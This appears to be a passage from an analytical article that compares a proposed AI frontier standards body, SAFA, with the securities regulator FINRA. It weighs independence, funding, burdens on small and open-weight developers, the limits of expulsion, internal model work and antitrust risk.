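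FINRA has also missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005 about investments sold by Allen Stanford's company. The fraud, which collapsed that year, involved about $7 billion. The SEC also missed warnings about Stanford, and repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud. Replacing industry money with taxpayers' money would therefore not guarantee better inspections.

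SAFA would find it harder than FINRA to stay independent of its members. More than 3,000 brokers fund FINRA, so it can punish one without endangering its budget. If three developers paid equally for SAFA, it would lose a third of its income if one left. The pool of experts is also small. 李 reports that the candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, the non-profit that now has staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Barnes would bring rare experience but would have to stay out of decisions on which evaluators to certify.

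Small companies may fear the cost more than the politics. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms in 2007 and has lost more than a third of them since. The financial crisis, mergers and cheaper online trading all contributed, so the decline doesn't prove that regulation drove small brokers out. But fixed compliance costs burden the smallest firms most. Hassabis would avoid much of this problem for AI by exempting models below the frontier. That exemption would not help an open-weight developer with a frontier model but little revenue. It would need a reduced fee and a vote on the standards. Hassabis suggested putting open-source representatives on the board, but the working group had not decided how outsiders would take part in SAFA.

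Expulsion would also be less effective against open-weight developers than it is against the brokers FINRA oversees. A broker needs continuing access to the market, so expulsion ends its business. But once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and a later ban would not remove the copies. To stop a dangerous open-weight model, a standards body would have to test it before publication, which is difficult if the developer is abroad and refuses to cooperate.

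Even developers that join may do dangerous work that the rules don't cover. Madoff ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, while FINRA had authority only over his brokerage. Hassabis's required test would similarly apply before a company deployed a model in the American market. A test at that point would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The rules would have to cover what developers do with models internally, and SAFA would need permission to inspect that work.

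SAFA could try to attract outsiders as the brokers' association did before 1983, by making membership commercially valuable. Hassabis told Axios that developers would see the frontier label as prestigious. Government departments and insurers could make membership more valuable by asking for SAFA's tests before they bought or insured a model. Meta would then have a reason to join even without a law. But if the founders themselves agreed to withhold business from companies that stayed out, they would risk an antitrust case. Journal du Net's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google DeepMind travaillent à la création d'un organe* (2026) noted that the planned body might need legislation to avoid competition problems. The law allowed the brokers' association to favour its members from the start, but Congress did not make everyone join until 45 years later.
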